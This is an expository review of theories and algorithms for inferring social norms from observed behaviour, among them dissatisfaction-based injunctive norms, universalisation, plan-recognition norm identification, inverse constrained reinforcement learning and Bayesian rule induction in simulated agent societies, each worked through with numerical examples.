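In the queue example, the observer raised her starting probability to 0.50 because pushing in hurts people, but the number was a guess. She could estimate it better with a theory of which actions communities tend to approve of, such as the one in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021). An injunctive norm is a shared belief about what people ought to do, as opposed to what they usually do.

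They start from the idea that people resent missing out. If outcome x happens when c could have happened instead, person i's dissatisfaction is:

d(i) = max[utility of c to i − utility of x to i, 0]

To score x, we add up each person's dissatisfaction over all the other possible outcomes, then add the totals for everyone involved. The outcome with the lowest total is the most appropriate. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of money in three ways, and each unit of money is worth one unit of utility:

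| Split | First person's dissatisfaction | Second person's dissatisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 15 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 0 | 15 |

The equal split is the most appropriate, even though neither person values equality and both just want more money. This would not follow if each outcome were compared only with the best one a person could have had. One person's gain is the other's loss, so their combined shortfall would be 10 for every split.

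The ranking depends heavily on which outcomes are possible. If the possible splits are (10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3) and (5, 5), the totals are 11, 8, 7, 8 and 14. The most appropriate split is now (8, 2), and the equal split is the least appropriate. When the sum to be divided is fixed, the most appropriate option under the theory is the middle one on the list, which is the equal split only if the list is symmetrical. So an observer who is wrong about the options may misjudge both what people gave up and what their community would approve of.

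People don't seem to judge this way. *On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a player could give another player up to $5 or take $1 from him. The dissatisfaction theory predicts that giving $2 is the most appropriate choice, because it is halfway between the extremes. But people rated giving $2.50 as most appropriate, as they do when taking isn't possible.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also show how to give extra weight to the dissatisfaction of some people, such as relatives, people with high status or the owners of what is being divided. According to Juan-Bartroli, the definition in the 2023 version of the theory includes a weight for each person. With equal weights, the three splits still have totals of 15, 10 and 15.

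The result for the ice-cream queue depends on these weights. When there are only two possible outcomes, the theory always rates the one with the higher total utility as more appropriate. Pushing in raises the customer's utility by 4 and lowers the utility of each person in line by 1. With six people in line, the theory therefore rates waiting as more appropriate. With three, it rates pushing in as more appropriate, and the people in line would surely disagree.

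We can fix this by assuming that people who arrived first have a claim to be served first, and weighting their losses by more than 4/3. But Kimbrough and Vostroknutov insist that researchers must know or estimate such weights beforehand, since otherwise the theory could fit anything. A newcomer to the beach doesn't know the weights, and most of what she is trying to learn is that arriving first gives people a claim.

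She also has to know how much each outcome matters to each person. Suppose the money can be divided in any way, and it is worth three times as much to the second person because he is poor. The most appropriate division then gives him three-quarters. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov admit that their theory assumes people are implausibly good at knowing what others want. It also assumes that everyone agrees on whose dissatisfaction counts, though they think disagreement about this is the source of many disagreements about norms. For example, people who disagree about eating meat may disagree about how much animals count.

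The theory does predict how strongly people should react to a broken prohibition, which would help an observer recognise one. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov rescale the totals so that the most appropriate outcome scores 1 and the least appropriate scores −1. The size of a violation is the gap between the best possible score and the best score still achievable after the act.

Suppose someone divides 10 units in whole numbers. An equal split scores 1, keeping 8 scores 0.28 and keeping everything scores −1, so the last two are violations of 0.72 and 2. The proposed punishment, which is proportional to the violation, would leave the person who kept 8 with no more than 3.2 and the person who kept everything with nothing. If bystanders reacted about equally to both, the observer would have reason to think this community uses a different standard.

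### What if everyone did the same?

Juan-Bartroli proposes a different way to work out what people will consider appropriate, which scores an action by the payoff each person would get if everyone did the same. Psychologists call judging actions this way *universalisation*, and it resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

This theory gives a more sensible answer for the short queue. If everybody went straight to the counter, they would be served no sooner on average, and they would all be jostled. Waiting in line is therefore better however short the line is, and the observer can infer this without already knowing that arriving first gives someone a claim to be served first.

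Dividing money is harder to universalise, because only one of the two people decides. Juan-Bartroli assumes that each person has an equal chance of being the one who decides. If whoever decides keeps all 10 units, each person has a half chance of 10 and a half chance of nothing. If utility equals money, this is worth 5, the same as an equal split, and all three splits tie. The equal split ranks first only if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, for example, keeping everything gives an expected utility of 1.58 and splitting equally gives 2.24.

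To test the theory, Juan-Bartroli had 203 people in Toulouse read about seven situations and rate how socially appropriate various actions would be. They could earn €7 by matching the most common rating in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say. The shared fund in the table is for groups of four people with €10 each. In the volunteering situations, everyone gets €10 if at least one person volunteers, but each volunteer pays €5.

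| Situation | Most appropriate, according to the theory | Most appropriate, according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Sharing €10 that the recipient earned | Give more than half | Give more than half |
| Sharing €10 that the giver earned | Give less than half | Give half |
| Shared fund that turns €1 into €1.20 for the group | Contribute everything | Contribute everything |
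| Shared fund that turns €1 into €0.80 for the group | Contribute nothing | Contribute everything |
| Volunteering in a group of 3 | Volunteer with a probability of 59% | Always volunteer |
| Volunteering in a group of 16 | Volunteer with a probability of 21% | Always volunteer |

In most of the cases where the theory fails, participants approved of actions that help others even though the group would be worse off if everyone took them. For example, each €1 put into the wasteful fund becomes €0.80, of which €0.60 goes to other people, and participants gave higher ratings to larger contributions.

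Juan-Bartroli therefore extends the theory by giving some weight to other people's payoffs, which he calls kindness. With enough weight on kindness, the extended theory can account for the ratings of the wasteful fund and of volunteering. But the weight can differ from person to person, which gives the theory more freedom to fit the data. In one of the money-sharing situations, the ratings of 35 of the 103 participants fitted universalisation alone, 37 fitted a mixture with kindness, 14 could have come from either, and 17 fitted neither.

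Participants also rated several possible reasons for their judgments. Juan-Bartroli (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper that 55% gave their highest rating, sometimes tied with another reason, to the statement that the result would be good for everyone if everyone chose the action. Significantly fewer, 45%, did so for the statement that the action did not harm others, although the average ratings of the two reasons did not differ reliably. Harm to others therefore seems to matter to many people's judgments too.

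These results support the simple clue that Malle and colleagues described, since people do tend to approve of whatever benefits others. But people can approve of an act without demanding it. Participants thought it most appropriate to volunteer every time in a group of 16, yet they might not blame somebody who left it to the other 15. A very generous act may even suggest that the person has gone beyond what any norm requires. The experiment also gave participants no behaviour to learn from, so it is evidence about the expectations people bring to a new community, not about how they revise them.

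### Norms that help nobody

Some norms have no obvious benefit for anyone. For example, Mentawai shamans must never eat eel, and an outsider would find it hard to see whom this helps. An agent that looked for norms only among helpful actions would never discover this taboo.

Suppose customers at the stand always walk all the way round it before joining the line. This benefits nobody and costs each of them 4. The observer initially gives such a norm a probability of 0.01. If the customers decide independently, each one who does it multiplies the odds by 7.4, as with waiting in line, so the probability rises to 0.07 after one customer, 0.80 after three and 0.97 after four. Her low starting probability delays the conclusion by only a few observations. If she had started at zero because the walk helps nobody, no number of customers could have raised the probability.

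Pointless norms that take no extra effort to follow are harder to learn this way. Suppose customers must join the line from the left, though joining from the right would be just as easy. Each customer who joins from the left only doubles the odds that the norm exists, so an observer who starts with a probability of 0.01 needs to see about ten of them to reach 0.90.

In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield called rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare "silly rules", and argued that they help people learn whether their neighbours will enforce the rules that matter. Serious violations may be too rare to show this, but neighbours who scold someone for a trivial breach will probably also object to theft. In their model, silly rules made a community's system of rules more robust and more adaptable when something shook people's confidence in it. If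 this is what silly rules are for, a newcomer should pay attention to how people react when someone breaks one, because the reaction is also evidence about the community's other rules.

Harmful norms are a more serious problem for theories that derive norms from people's welfare. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov don't claim to explain every norm, and accept that many lasting patterns of behaviour leave people worse off than they could be. They suggest that their theory describes how critics judge such practices, as when someone condemns child marriage by comparing the girl's life with the better one she could have had. An observer who used the theory to guess the norms of a community that practises child marriage would therefore expect people there to forbid it.

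The clue about rare harmful acts doesn't help either, since the practice is common. But harm to others can still reveal a norm if the person doing the harm cares about the victim. Suppose marrying a daughter early benefits her parents by 2 and harms her by 10. An observer who ignores the daughter sees parents doing what benefits them, and the likelihood ratio for a norm with a penalty of 8 is only 1.4. An observer who knows that the parents care about their daughter 0.6 times as much as about themselves sees them giving up 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and the ratio is 7.4. The ratio would be far lower if the parents believed that early marriage protects their daughter, because they would not think they were giving anything up.

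## How do algorithms compare observed plans with plans not taken?

An observer at the ice-cream stand has only a few options to compare, but someone crossing a city could take thousands of routes, and an artificial agent watching her needs a procedure for finding the ones she passed up. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no algorithm could yet use this kind of evidence to learn norms, though researchers in two separate fields had already been working on the problem for several years. Researchers who study societies of software agents compared what an agent did with other ways of reaching the same goal, and roboticists also compared how good the alternatives were.

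### Other plans for the same goal

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe an agent that enters an unfamiliar society and learns its norms by watching others comply. Most earlier programs learned from sanctions, so they had little evidence to learn from where people rarely broke the rules. Although the paper only appeared online in 2020, *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) lists it as a workshop paper from 2013.

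The agent starts with a *plan library*, which lists the ways of doing each task. For example, travelling between two cities might consist of flying to a connecting city and then flying on. The agent uses the library to work out the task from the steps, much as a reader works out the structure of a sentence from its words. Because it starts with the library, the agent already knows what people can do and has to learn only what they are allowed or required to do.

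To illustrate what a norm looks like in their system, Oren and Meneguzzi use a trip from Aberdeen to Paris and a rule against passing through London. Suppose travellers can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and the agent sees a woman go through Amsterdam. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It identifies her goal, which is to get from Aberdeen to Paris.
2. It marks everything she did on the way as possibly required and definitely not prohibited. Amsterdam gets both marks.
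3. It generates every other plan with the same start and the same goal. Here there are two, one through London and one through Dublin.
4. It marks whatever appears in those plans but not in hers as possibly prohibited, which adds London and Dublin.
5. It updates its running lists. Anything that someone has done comes off the list of possible prohibitions, and anything that someone has left out comes off the list of possible prescriptions.

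If the next traveller goes through Dublin, then evidently Dublin is allowed and Amsterdam is not required. London is now the only connecting city that might be prohibited, and it remains so until someone changes planes there. The rule in the example covers all journeys, so the agent would also have to watch people travel between other cities. The rule applies only to people passing through, so someone who flies to London for a concert doesn't break it.

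Being in Paris stays on the list of possible prescriptions because everyone who travels to Paris ends up there. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the list will include some things people do only because they have no alternative, and they leave filtering these out to future work.

The algorithm's conclusions depend on its first step, in which it settles on a single plan and attaches no probability to it. If the woman went through Amsterdam to have lunch with her sister, a flight through London would not have given her what she wanted, so it wasn't a real alternative. The agent would still count her trip as a sign that London is prohibited.

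In an earlier, unpublished test, Oren and Meneguzzi had agents drive around a simulated road network with rules such as a ban on left turns. A newcomer using a simpler version of the algorithm identified the rules when all the drivers obeyed them. But after only a few trips, it also listed many prescriptions that didn't exist.

### When some people break the rule

The basic algorithm permanently rejects the prohibition if it observes even one traveller changing planes in London. Oren and Meneguzzi's extension keeps two counts for each possible prohibition. The first is the number of times people avoided something that an alternative plan included, and the second is the number of times they did it. The algorithm accepts the prohibition if the ratio of the first count to the second is above a chosen threshold.

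Suppose that of 20 travellers, 11 go through Amsterdam, 8 through Dublin and 1 through London:

| City | Avoided | Used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Dublin | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Amsterdam | 9 | 11 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 5, the algorithm accepts only the prohibition on London, even though one traveller broke it.

The counts have some odd consequences. The algorithm accepts a prohibition if nobody has ever broken it, even if nobody had a reason to. Changing planes in Tokyo on the way to Paris would therefore count as possibly prohibited, although no sensible plan includes it. The first count also goes up once for every alternative plan, so if the library lists five flights through London as five plans, each traveller who avoids London counts five times. The published steps record evidence for prescriptions but never against them, so, taken literally, they would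 make nearly everything travellers do look required. This last problem is probably an oversight, and is easy to fix by counting the trips that could have included an action but didn't.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, judged that the extension needed too much memory to be practical, so they replaced the counts with probabilities. For each possible norm, their method calculates the odds that it exists versus there being no norms. The method assumes a person first decides whether to comply. If she does, she picks from the plans that don't break the norm. Otherwise, she picks from all of them.

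Suppose nine in ten travellers decide to comply, and the three connecting cities are equally popular. Without a norm, two-thirds of travellers would avoid London anyway. With a norm, the share would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 97%. Each traveller who avoids London multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.45, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 41. If an eleventh traveller then goes through London, the combined multiplier falls to about 4, and the agent can keep learning.

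The method also learns from visible punishment, allowing for a small chance that someone punishes a person who has broken no norm. In Cranefield and colleagues' tests, it needed fewer observations than existing methods. It can't always distinguish between norms, though. If London and Amsterdam were the only connecting cities, a ban on connecting through London would have the same effect as a requirement to connect through Amsterdam.

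Neither counting nor assuming that the cities are equally popular measures how much a traveller gives up by avoiding one. If changing planes in Dublin added a whole day to the trip, nobody would do it, and Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm would list Dublin as possibly prohibited alongside London. They admit that differences in cost between plans cause such errors. Cranefield and colleagues' model can give more weight to the plans a person is more likely to choose, which would help. If 80% of travellers would go through London without a norm, each one who avoids it multiplies the odds of a norm against it by 4.6 instead of 1.45. But the agent needs a way to estimate that 80%.

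### Which ban best explains the detours?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate these percentages from the reward of each route. Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually infer a person's rewards from her behaviour. Scobee and Sastry instead take the rewards as known and infer the constraints, which can rule out a place, an action or any other feature of a route.

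For a set of constraints C, the probability that a person takes route r is:

P(r | C) = exp(β × R(r)) / Z(C) if r breaks no constraint in C, and 0 if it does

R(r) is the total reward of the route, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × R) over all the routes that C allows. This is noisy-rational choice among whole routes, with the forbidden ones removed. If people choose independently, the probability of all the observed routes is the product of their individual probabilities.

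Adding a constraint that nobody has broken reduces Z(C) and leaves the numerator unchanged, so it makes every observed route more probable. If a share p of people would have taken a forbidden route without the ban, each person who avoids it multiplies the odds that the ban exists by 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose people walk across a park by one of four routes, and β is 1. The shortest route, across a lawn, is worth −2, and the others are worth −4, −5 and −6.

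| Route | Reward | Share of people who would take it without a ban | Likelihood ratio for a ban on it if three walkers avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | −2 | 83% | 207 |
| Short path | −4 | 11% | 1.4 |
| Long path | −5 | 4% | 1.1 |
| Longest path | −6 | 1.5% | 1.05 |

If three walkers all avoid the lawn, the odds of a ban on it rise by a factor of about 207. An observer who initially gave the ban a probability of 0.2 would now give it 0.98. But three walkers avoiding the longest path would be almost no evidence of a ban, since hardly anyone would take that path anyway. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm would list both routes as possible prohibitions without distinguishing between them.

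The same reasoning gave a likelihood ratio of 7.4 for one person waiting in the ice-cream queue. Here the penalty for breaking the rule is effectively infinite, which would raise that ratio to 8.4.

### The greedy search

A realistic environment has far too many combinations of constraints to check, so Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time. At each step, they discard any constraint that somebody has broken and add the one that rules out the largest share of the routes people would otherwise take. They then recalculate the shares and repeat.

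This is called a greedy search because it takes the biggest immediate gain at each step. It can miss the best combination, but after two steps the chosen constraints rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and the figure is at least 63% for any number of steps.

The search also needs a stopping rule, because if the only aim is to make the observations as probable as possible, the best answer is always to forbid everything that nobody has done. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1 for their main results. Each constraint improves the match by ln(1 / (1 − p)).

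In the park, suppose two of the three walkers took the short path and one took the long path. The algorithm can ban only the lawn or the longest path. It bans the lawn first, which improves the match by 1.78. With the lawn banned, 9% of people would take the longest path, so banning that as well would improve the match by only 0.094. This is just below the threshold, so the search stops with only the lawn banned, which is the right answer.

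If all three walkers had taken the short path, the algorithm would have banned both of the other paths too. Even if only the lawn were off limits, all three would take the short path 29% of the time. Scobee and Sastry found the same weakness in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where a low threshold and fewer than ten observed routes produced many false constraints. With 100 routes and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found only real constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but people heading for that goal would have had little reason to move that way.

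They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first estimated the rewards from people's walks across the empty floor, then used the walks around the obstacle to find out what had changed. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle but also marked three empty squares. It left some squares inside the obstacle unmarked because the constraints it had already found were enough to keep people away from them.

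This way of estimating rewards could also help an agent learn norms. If it can watch people cross a similar lawn where walking on the grass is allowed, it doesn't have to guess how much they like a shortcut.

### How the assumptions affect the answer

The figure of 207 depends on the observer being right about the rewards. If the lawn is muddy and crossing it is really worth −5, three walkers who avoid it make a ban only about twice as likely. An observer who doesn't know about the mud will be almost certain of a ban that may not exist. A fence around the lawn would mislead her in the same way as the rope at the ice-cream stand.

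As in the queue, the answer also depends on β. With β = 0.1, three detours make a ban only 3 times more likely.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires that nobody breaks the rule. If a hundred people walk around the lawn and one walks across it, the method gives a ban zero probability. We can avoid this by modeling the rule as a penalty for breaking it, as in the ice-cream queue. With a penalty of 4 for crossing the lawn, seeing three people walk around it makes the norm about 160 times more likely, and seeing a fourth cross it reduces this to about 16 times.

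Whether an agent learns a ban or a penalty also affects how it behaves elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a shortcut is worth 10 and a detour is worth 9, yet experts always take the detour. An agent could explain this by a ban on the shortcut, or by any penalty greater than 1, such as 1.2. If the detour is worth only 8.6 somewhere else, an agent that learned the ban will still take it, but one that learned the penalty of 1.2 will take the shortcut, which is worth 8.8 after the penalty.

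For an agent avoiding a collision, the ban is clearly safer. But norms vary in strength and have exceptions, such as crossing a lawn to help someone who has collapsed on it. A method that learns only absolute bans can't represent these exceptions or differences in strength.

### Learning constraints in larger environments

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a list of places and actions short enough to check one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed in each situation. A simulated agent learns to maximize reward while respecting these estimates. Training then lowers the network's estimates for things the agent does that the human or robot demonstrators don't. The two steps alternate until the agent behaves like the demonstrators.

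Researchers tested whether a constraint that a network learns from one agent applies to others. A simulated four-legged robot had to stay out of part of its environment. The researchers then gave the learned constraint to a robot with a different body and a different task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed about as well as experts. Two simpler methods also kept the new robots out of the forbidden area, but they ruled out so much else that the robots did their tasks badly. An agent that learns norms needs this kind of transfer because a rule against walking on the lawn applies to people who are in the park for many different reasons.

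Later work relaxes several other assumptions, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Some methods handle environments where the same action can have different outcomes. Others allow occasional violations as long as the average stays below a limit. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to many possible constraints instead of choosing one. A related method lets the user specify how confident it should be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the real one. A few methods learn rewards and constraints together, although different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour equally well.

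Even when the rewards are known, different constraints can fit the same behaviour. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that explains it. But if everyone walks around a lawn, a ban on crossing its central strip explains this just as well as a ban on crossing any of it. An agent that chose the smaller ban might infer that cutting across a corner was allowed.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) uses forgone benefits even more directly. It starts with demonstrations in which nobody breaks a constraint. The program first learns how actions change the situation. It then randomly changes short stretches of the demonstrated behaviour, predicts the results, and keeps the versions that would have earned more reward. It treats these as probably forbidden, since otherwise the demonstrator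 would have chosen them.

The comparison has to include what happens afterwards. A walker who cuts a corner may save ten seconds but end up behind a fence. The program therefore adds an estimate of the future reward at the end of each stretch. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's choices are the best possible and all the predictions are exact, any altered version that scores higher must break a constraint somewhere. In practice neither condition holds exactly, so the researchers tested how often the conclusion held. Across five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the altered versions that the program kept broke the hidden constraint.

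In one of these tasks, a four-legged robot earned more reward the faster it went, but the demonstrators obeyed a speed limit that the program had to discover. A robot trained on the learned limit broke the real one in about 3 of every 1,000 time steps. With the main earlier method, which had also learned from extra data that could include violations, the figure was 88.

However, forgone benefits alone were not enough to locate the limit. When the researchers trained the program only on the higher-scoring alternatives, it judged well which situations were more likely to be forbidden, but it set the boundary so strictly that it rejected every test example. It also needed a second clue, how the demonstrators behaved close to the limit. A robot whose goal is to go fast will travel almost exactly at the speed limit, so its speed shows where the limit is. Used alone, this second clue made the learned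 constraints too lenient in four of the five tasks, and combining the two clues worked much better than using either one.

The main method still assumes that the reward is known. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned estimate, violations increased in all five tasks. A better estimate reduced the violations, but the researchers trained it on how the true reward responds to small changes, which an agent watching strangers would not know.

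### Was the 2019 statement correct?

Malle and colleagues' statement that no algorithm could use forgone consequences was too strong even when they made it. Oren and Meneguzzi had compared observed plans with alternatives six years earlier, and Cranefield and colleagues had turned the comparison into odds by 2016. Scobee and Sastry also describe a 2018 method by Glen Chou, a co-author of the October 2026 paper, and two colleagues. It generated routes with a higher reward than the demonstrator's and inferred that something on those routes must be off limits. This reasoning is very close to the argument about the ice-cream queue.

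But none of these methods did everything that Malle and colleagues had in mind. Oren and Meneguzzi looked for norms but ignored how much people gave up by following them. Chou and his colleagues accounted for what people gave up, but they were looking for any kind of constraint, not just norms. None of the methods considered how an action helps or harms other people. Malle and colleagues also complained more broadly that there was no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, and these algorithms do little to provide one.

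### Lions and lawns

Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with a cartoon in which an expert takes the longer of two routes because the shorter one crosses a bridge with a lion on it. An agent that sees the detour can learn to avoid the bridge without knowing about the lion. This keeps the agent safe, but the bridge is dangerous whether or not anyone has a rule about it. Scobee and Sastry likewise treat a road's speed limit and the limits of a car's engine as the same kind of constraint.

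An agent that mistakes the danger from the lion for a norm will expect people to disapprove of anyone who uses the bridge, and may disapprove of them too. If it mistakes the norm against walking on the grass for a danger, it may walk there once it learns that the grass is harmless.

As at the ice-cream stand, people's reactions to a breach help tell the two apart. Suppose a tourist walks across the lawn unharmed and three people shout at her. In Scobee and Sastry's method, her walk reduces the probability of a ban to zero, so the algorithm would discard the norm even though the shouting is clear evidence for it. Cranefield and colleagues' method would count her walk as some evidence against the norm and the shouting as evidence for it.

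## How can an agent learn norms from people who want different things?

Most methods for inferring constraints assume a known reward, for example that everyone in a park wants to cross it quickly. But some people are late for a train, and others have come to look at the roses. An agent that can't tell what each person wants can still learn the park's rules if it assumes that goals vary from person to person while norms apply to everyone.

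### Different wants, one norm

Suppose that crossing the lawn is worth 4 more than taking the path to a walker in a hurry, and 4 less to a walker who loves the roses along the path. With β = 0.5 and a penalty of 8 for breaking a norm against walking on the grass, these are the chances that each keeps to the path:

| Walker | Without a norm | With a norm | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 12% | 88% | 7.4 |
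| Loves roses | 88% | 99.8% | 1.1 |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 94% | 1.9 |

If the observer can't tell the two kinds of walker apart, each person who keeps to the path is weak evidence of a norm, but five of them together raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.85. If the observer can see that two of the five are in a hurry, the probability rises to 0.95.

This works only if the observer assumes the walkers' wants are independent of one another. If she thinks everyone in the park shares one taste but doesn't know which, the same five walkers raise the probability of a norm only to 0.42, because a shared taste is hard to rule out, as it was with queueing.

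People probably assume something in between, since Duan and colleagues' participants inferred some desire as well as a norm from the same movements. Children seem to start looking for agreement early. Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, found that between the ages of two and five, children become increasingly sensitive to whether several people do the same thing.

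Watching people who want different things also helps an observer learn the limits of a rule. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a program that watches people do a single task tends to forbid everything they didn't do. If everyone it watches in a park walks from the gate to the station, the program may treat the duck pond as off limits. Seeing a family feed the ducks corrects this mistake.

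Kim and colleagues also worked out when such demonstrations identify a constraint exactly. The program needs demonstrations of as many distinct ways of behaving as there are combinations of situation and action, and none can be a mixture of the others. A grid of 25 squares with five possible moves would require 125 ways of behaving. Each demonstrator must also have been able to do better by breaking the constraint, so the proof relies on forgone benefits even when goals vary. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic for most problems and aim for a constraint good enough to keep a robot safe.

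### A village with apples and a dirty river

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that assume norms are shared. The agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river. They eat apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

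Each agent wants to maximize its own reward, minus the expected cost of breaking norms:

R′(i) = R(i) − [sum over all candidate norms of P(norm) × C(norm) × V(norm)]

R(i) is what agent i gains from an action, P is how strongly the agent believes in a norm, C is the agent's penalty for breaking that norm, and V is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. In the simulation, an apple is worth 1, an action subtracts 0.01, and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. By this formula, an agent that is 30% sure that taking a certain apple is forbidden would value taking it at 1 − 0.01 − 0.3 = 0.69.

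The norms are rules written in a simple logical language. A prohibition names an action and a result the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. A prescription, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call an obligation, has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

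Planning under all these rules at once would be difficult, so the agents switch between two modes. Normally they collect apples while obeying the prohibitions, without planning for prescriptions that might be triggered later. When something triggers a prescription, they stop collecting apples and work towards its goal, still obeying the prohibitions. If several prescriptions are waiting, they deal with them in the order they were triggered.

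The formula weights each norm by its probability, but the agents use simpler methods. In the main experiment, the learner obeyed every norm to which it assigned a probability of at least 95% and ignored the rest.

### Learning by watching the neighbours

The learner works out how valuable each action would be to a neighbour if a given norm were in force. It converts these values into action probabilities using a noisy-rational choice model with β = 1, then updates its beliefs about the norms using Bayes' rule.

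We can estimate roughly how fast the learner becomes confident in a norm by ignoring everything that happens after the current step. A neighbour stands beside an apple in someone else's territory. The neighbour will leave it alone 27% of the time if no norm forbids taking it, and 50% of the time if one does, because taking it and leaving it are then equally good. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.9. The learner initially gives every candidate norm a probability of 0.05, so it needs to see about ten apples left alone for that probability to pass 0.95.

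Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan made two simplifications. First, the learner assumes that its neighbours already know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each one believes. Second, it judges each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. The simulation had 68 candidate norms, which can be combined in about 300 billion billion ways, but judging them separately means the learner only has to track 68 numbers, one for each norm.

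In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents, one of each appearance, for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed five of the 68 candidate norms: two prohibitions and three prescriptions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tried smaller numbers of norms, with 13 runs per condition. In the table, recall is the share of real norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were real.

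| Steps | Recall, five norms | Precision, five norms | Recall, one norm | Precision, one norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The learner found most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and feedback had needed millions. But it also accepted many norms that didn't exist. The averages imply that by the end it had accepted roughly 13 norms, four of them real. It accepted about 9 to 12 false norms whether the community had one norm or five, and watching longer lowered its precision.

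### Three kinds of mistake

The learner never became confident of one real norm, which required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the grid to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the norm didn't exist.

Suppose the learner expects a farmer who knows the rule to pay on time in 90% of cases, and a farmer without the rule to pay in 1%. It sees three payments and seven missed deadlines, which make the rule about 13 times less likely. If it realised how hard the rule was to obey, and expected farmers who knew it to pay in only 30% of cases, the same ten observations would make the rule about 2,400 times more likely. People allow for this kind of difficulty when they see a man run after a bus and miss it, and infer that he wanted to catch it.

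The learner also made the opposite mistake, inferring a prohibition from something that merely never happened. It came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so the neighbours had no chance to break such a rule and gave up nothing by following it. The shaman who avoids flounder in a place without flounders also gives up nothing, but his taboo is real.

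The learner made its remaining mistakes because it judged norms separately. A cleaner who always cleans the river at 30% dirt also complies with a rule to clean it at 40%. Suppose the learner's observations are 400 times more probable if at least one of the two rules exists than if neither does, and fit both rules equally well. A learner that judged the rules together would give each a probability of about 0.50, because either one could explain the behaviour. A learner that judges them separately gives each a probability of 0.955 and accepts both.

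Some of these false norms are harmless, since an agent that cleans the river at 30% can also believe in the 40% rule without acting differently. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't report how many were harmless. But an agent that refuses to move when the river gets dirty could cause problems, particularly if it is close enough to clean the river.

The simulation was also an easy test in some ways. The five real norms were all on the learner's list. The learner could see everything its neighbours did, and they chose their actions using the same kind of planning that it used to interpret them. Most importantly for learning from people who want different things, an apple was worth exactly 1 to every agent, and the learner knew this. The agents had the same tastes and wanted different apples because they stood in different places.

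### Passing norms on

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans. Six agents lived on the grid, two of each appearance, and only three knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer that knew none of the norms replaced it. Every ten steps, each agent now chose at random which norms to obey, picking each norm with a probability equal to its belief in that norm.

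The prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. With lifespans of 600 steps, the prescriptions still did not reliably survive, and sometimes the whole community forgot them. One reason is that a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, while all five neighbours showed it how to behave around apples.

The random draws probably made this worse. If an agent is 80% sure of a duty that takes 30 steps, it has to draw that duty three times in a row to finish it, which happens about half the time. Its neighbours see the abandoned attempts and become less sure of the duty themselves, so they abandon it more often too.

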